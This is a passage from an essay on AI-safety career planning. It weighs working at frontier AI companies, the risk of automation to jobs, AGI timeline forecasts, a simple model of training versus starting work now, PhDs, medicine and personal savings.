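The problem is sharpest inside the companies that build the most advanced AI. They have some of the strongest safety teams, and people there can put an idea into a product themselves. But Todd notes that staff who disagree with a company's mission tend to leave within a couple of years, and that nearly all of OpenAI's most safety-minded people have left. He thinks much of the dispute depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who think it very likely want an indefinite pause and see working at these companies as useless or harmful, while those who expect humanity to get through, and want to improve the odds, are much more in favor of it.

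He is also suspicious of how convenient the second view can be, since it sends people to famous, fast-growing companies that pay very well. He suggests judging a company by the hard decisions it has made, and giving friends a written promise to leave under specific conditions.

Even so, Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that he would ideally want some safety-minded people at every leading company. A handful of them could take the easiest steps to reduce risk and raise the alarm if something got badly out of control. He doubts that most people could keep this up at a company they consider reckless, because people come to resemble their colleagues. Raising the alarm also depends on what staff are allowed to say, so someone considering such a job should ask what they may tell outside evaluators, and who decides.

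Good safety research also happens outside these companies. Todd points to Redwood Research, an independent group that helped pioneer AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted.

### Could AI automate these jobs first?

In May, Qureshi asked Todd whether people who care about their own security should become nurses instead, since many of the jobs Todd recommends are in research and engineering, which AI may automate early. Todd answered with the bottleneck argument that the parts of AI research left to people should become more valuable, probably until something close to full AGI arrives. He argued that people who leave too soon miss the years when their work matters most, and that they could move afterwards to jobs where customers want a human.

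This is convincing for people who already do the part of the job that remains, but much less so for someone trying to enter the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that recent advances in AI have been shifting demand towards senior researchers, and predicts that the need for junior ones will keep falling. That resembles the pattern in the American payroll data. A 23-year-old can't count on reaching the valuable part of the job before AI takes over the work they would have learned from.

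Todd also doubts that a job safe from automation for 40 years is worth much. He argues that the job won't help if AI causes a catastrophe, and that if it doesn't, society may be a hundred times richer and able to look after everyone. That leaves out people who lose their wages, own very little and live under a government that doesn't share the gains. Todd thinks inequality would have to grow enormously, with no redistribution at all, before people ended up worse off than today. He may be right, but if he is wrong, a worker with no savings would suffer more than he would.

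### Where the two skill lists overlap

The primer lists skills for helping with AI, while *How not to lose your job to AI*, 80,000 Hours' 2025 article on hedging, lists six groups of skills for staying valuable. Todd wrote both, and the two lists overlap a good deal.

| Choice | For a person's own security | For direct work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and government | Strong: citizens want people to make decisions | Strong, though posts can be tied to a city or a nationality |
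| Information security | Strong: more AI means more systems to protect | Strong: keeps powerful models from being stolen |
| Running organisations | Strong: managers can direct AI agents | Strong: employers report a shortage |
| Applying AI to real problems | Strong: Todd's top recommendation | Useful training, but helps only if the problem matters |
| Communications | Good for those who earn an audience's trust | Good: few people understand the risks well |
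| Machine-learning engineering for safety | Uncertain: AI is already very good at coding | Strong for those who get in |
| Forecasting | Weak: AI may soon beat most people at some kinds | Useful |
| Complex physical skills | Good while robots lag | Little effect |

The first four rows are the best choices for someone who wants both protection from automation and influence over AI. The skill in each row serves both aims, but a particular job may serve only one. A security engineer at a supermarket chain is well protected and has no effect on how AI develops, but could later apply to an AI company or a regulator. Nearly half the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board called for security skills, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and few programs teach them. It is less clear how long security will protect against automation, because AI is becoming very good at finding and exploiting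 software flaws.

Applying AI needs the most care because the same job can serve either aim. The primer suggests joining a start-up that builds on AI to learn how to run an organisation, and the 2025 article recommends the same move for job security. Two years there might prepare someone very well for an operations post at a safety group, but someone who never leaves has only protected their own career against automation.

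## How the time left changes the plan: acting now, PhDs and savings

Someone who spends two years at a start-up before moving to a safety group is betting that there will still be useful work to do when they arrive. A student who starts a PhD makes the same bet over five or six years. Whether the bet is good depends on when very capable AI arrives, and forecasts range from 2027 to about 2050. Much of that range comes from forecasters predicting different things.

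### What forecasters expect

The earliest forecast dates are for AI that can do AI research. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at least a 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He drew on public tests. In 2022, a leading model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 30 seconds. By early 2026, a leading model could complete about half of those that take a person about 12 hours. He didn't think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but argued that it may not need to, because most progress in AI comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

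Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, went further in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, the most bullish member of the group had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast could easily change again.

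Broader panels give much later dates for a more demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) by 2047. Experts also gave a 25% chance that it would happen before 2040 if it happens this century, which is about a 20% chance overall.

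The panel's dates may well be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

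But most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The panel's definition of AGI covers every desk job, including messy work that mathematics tests don't measure. Todd's comparison is a good reason to move the panel's date earlier, but it doesn't show by how much.

Which forecast matters also depends on a person's aim. For someone who wants to influence AI, the critical period may begin as soon as AI can do AI research. Todd told 80,000 Hours in May that each leading company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, and that five years of AI progress might happen in one. Someone worried about their own pay needs to know when employers will use AI for their job, which could be years later.

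Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, advises against planning for any single year. In *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% range is 3 to 100 years away. Even people known for short timelines have wide ranges. Before the November update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at almost all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then.

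### How long to spend preparing

Todd's timing argument weighs leverage, which is how much difference one person's effort makes, against a person's ability to help. Leverage falls as more people start working on the risks, while ability rises with experience. Todd thinks someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. The best time to aim for is somewhere between now, when leverage is highest, and the later date when ability peaks.

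Suppose a graduate's ability grows by 30% a year while their leverage falls by 15%. Their effort becomes worth about 10% more each year they wait (1.30 × 0.85 ≈ 1.10), so they should keep preparing. Once their ability grows by only 10% a year, their effort loses value each year they wait (1.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.94), so they should start the work they were preparing for.

This is why Todd's advice varies with age. In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, he suggests that people under 24 should mostly build career capital, people over 30 should mostly use the skills they have, and those in between could do either. In May he added that most people should plan for AGI arriving a little later than the shortest scenario.

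Todd assumes that leverage is highest if AGI comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives reasons to doubt this. If AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, few people will be working on the risks, so each of them can do more to prevent an AI takeover. If it happens in 2035, the field will have had eight more years to train people and learn what works. Society will also have had longer to prepare for other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power, so Forethought estimates that avoiding a takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case. At the top of that range, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in 2027.

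Forethought concludes that work to prevent a takeover probably has the most leverage if automated AI research is two to ten years away. Within that range, experienced researchers and policymakers have the most leverage if it comes early, and donors if it comes late. Work to improve the future in other ways probably has the most leverage if automated AI research is more than ten years away. Forethought's percentages rest on guesses about things like China's future influence and deserve little trust, but the distinction between people who could start useful work tomorrow and people who couldn't seems sound.

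Ord also thinks people working on AI probably undervalue slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time. The risk of being too late therefore removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines. But he accepts that work done now may count for more because so few people are doing it.

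### A worked example

A simple model shows how much that extra weight matters. Its numbers are illustrative. A graduate can either start working on AI now or train first:

- **p** is the chance that AGI arrives before the training ends, in which case the training pays nothing.
- **L** is how many times more a given effort counts if AGI comes that early.
- **m** is how many times the training multiplies the graduate's later ability.

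Starting now is worth L if AGI comes early and 1 if it comes late, so its expected value is pL + (1 − p). Training is worth nothing if AGI comes early and m if it comes late, so its expected value is (1 − p)m. Training is therefore better only if

m > 1 + pL/(1 − p)

The table gives the smallest multiple that would justify training.

| Chance that AGI comes first | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
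| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 |

If there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives before training ends, and effort counts three times as much in that case (L = 3), training is worthwhile only if it makes the graduate about 2.3 times as effective. If effort counts ten times as much, the graduate has to become 5.3 times as effective. A career in government that multiplied someone's influence by ten would exceed both thresholds. Todd thinks that spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. In the model with L = 3, this holds only if the chance of AGI within that year is below about 9%.

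The model's harshest assumption is that training becomes worthless once AGI arrives. But Todd expects unusually good chances to help to continue for 1 to 10 years afterwards, while companies and governments decide how to use the new systems. If the training kept half its value after AGI, the 5.3 would fall to about 1.7, a bigger change than cutting the chance of early AGI from 30% to 10% would make. So a graduate choosing a course should consider whether its skills would still be useful in the years just after AGI, as well as how soon AGI might come.

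The model also leaves out any useful work people do while they train, which makes training look worse than it is. But it undervalues starting now too, because it assumes that people never improve by learning on the job.

### PhDs and medicine

In his 2025 article on hedging for 80,000 Hours, Todd advised caution about long training such as PhDs and medicine, because AI is automating work faster than earlier technologies did and its effects are hard to predict. He was comfortable with one or two years of training, and thought most people should still finish college. He said a longer course could make sense for students who can do useful work along the way, who expect slow AI progress or who have no better option. He added that true expertise may become more valuable, but that the standard for it will keep rising as AI improves.

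How well a PhD suits the student can matter more than how soon AGI is expected. Many American programs begin with a year or two of classes, but after that a PhD is often more like a junior research job than school. A student who works on AI safety under a supportive supervisor may publish something useful long before graduating. Some research careers are also almost closed to people without the degree. But a student with a distant supervisor and a topic they don't much like may gain little, even if AGI is 30 years away. The sooner AGI is likely to arrive, the better the fit has to be for a PhD to be worthwhile.

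Even unfinished research might be useful. According to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, future AI systems could continue incomplete research on AI alignment, and without that research people would have to rely more on AI's own judgment about what to study. This is some comfort to a student with an ambitious safety topic who may run out of time, but it doesn't improve the student's job prospects.

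Medicine takes even longer and teaches little that bears on how AI develops, so the main case for it is as a hedge or as a way to help patients. It has strengths as a hedge because doctors control professional certification and form a powerful lobby. The main risk is lower pay. Todd suggested in his interview with 80,000 Hours that a nurse with AI might take over work that now needs a doctor, because the AI would supply the ten years of experience. Something similar happened to London's taxi drivers, who used to have to memorise the city's streets. By Todd's account, the number of drivers tripled after ride-hailing apps arrived, and their pay fell by about 20%. In healthcare, he guesses that wages will hold steady or grow more slowly rather than collapse. But for a student choosing medicine mainly for the salary, what matters is how much doctors earn from the late 2030s, since the student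 may not qualify until then.

The economics student with the consultancy offer might also consider a PhD. If they started in 2027 and took six years, they would finish in 2033. The PhD would be a poor choice if they only wanted to put off a decision, but much better if they could study the economics of AI, publish by 2029 and then compete for policy jobs that prefer a doctorate.

### Savings and the "permanent underclass"

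Training protects people only as long as someone will pay for human work. Some people fear that AI will make their labour worthless before they can build up any capital, leaving them in a "permanent underclass" with no wages to save and so no way to buy a share of the new wealth. The fear has some basis in economics, because if machines can do every job, income goes to whoever owns the chips and robots. Todd points out that wealth is already far more unequal than income, so he expects inequality to rise in the long run unless something such as taxes offsets it.

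Future wages could depend on whether AI can do every task. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI and economics, built a model of automation called GATE. According to 80,000 Hours, under the model's default assumptions wages rise about tenfold by 2037, because the tasks that still need people hold back a fast-growing economy. Wages then collapse as AI takes over the last of those tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely, with everyone working on that 1%. Todd compares this to farming, which once employed almost everyone and now employs a couple of percent of workers in rich countries, while other kinds of work have grown.

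GATE describes a fast scenario. As Todd recalls it, AI can do 10% of tasks in 2026 and 100% in the early 2030s. He didn't think AI had quite reached 10% by May, and most of the forecasting panel would consider the early 2030s far too soon for 100%.

For savers, the boom matters as much as the collapse. Someone who earns $60,000 today would earn $600,000 at GATE's peak, and saving a tenth of that would put away a year of their present salary. If GATE is roughly right, a graduate shouldn't turn down a useful fellowship just to save a few thousand dollars now. But some people's wages can fall even when wages rise overall. A junior analyst who loses their job early and can't find another might miss the boom, so people in exposed jobs have the strongest reason to start saving now.

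One reply to the fear of an underclass is that people will always be needed for what the economist Alex Imas calls "relational jobs", where customers want the work partly because a human does it. Todd's examples include nannies, artists and luxury services. Imas observes that people tend to buy more of this work as they get richer, so these jobs could become GATE's last 1%. But 80,000 Hours doubts there would be enough of them for everyone who needed one, since not everyone can be an artist. Customers may also settle for a much cheaper machine. Todd says he doesn't know which outcome is more likely. He sees nothing that would stop human wages from falling if AI can produce far more than people can with the same energy.

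Another reply, from Todd, is that society would be rich enough to support everyone. In his example, the world becomes 100 times wealthier and billionaires 1,000 times richer, yet an ordinary person is still 100 times better off. The last figure doesn't follow from the first two. If billionaires began with 10% of all wealth, they would end up owning everything. Todd is right that even a little redistribution from such an economy could make most people far richer than they are now. But that would depend on governments, and he accepts that this is a reason to save more.

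Even modest savings might make a large difference. If total wealth grew a hundredfold and a person's investments kept pace, $20,000 would become $2 million. Having some savings rather than none could therefore matter more than having a lot rather than a little. It is harder to choose investments that would keep pace. Forethought notes that shares in today's leading AI companies look best if AGI comes soon. If it takes longer, progress may stall and prices may crash, or rivals may overtake those companies. Spreading savings widely protects against both risks.

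Savings also make it easier to work directly on AI. Someone with several months of living costs saved can take a three-month fellowship that guarantees no job afterwards, or leave a company they now think is reckless. Saving leaves less to donate, though, and Todd urges people who consider AI the most pressing problem to donate to work on it. He thinks money can achieve a lot in the next few years. But if Forethought is right that donors have more leverage when AGI is further off, many people could save first and give some of the money away later.
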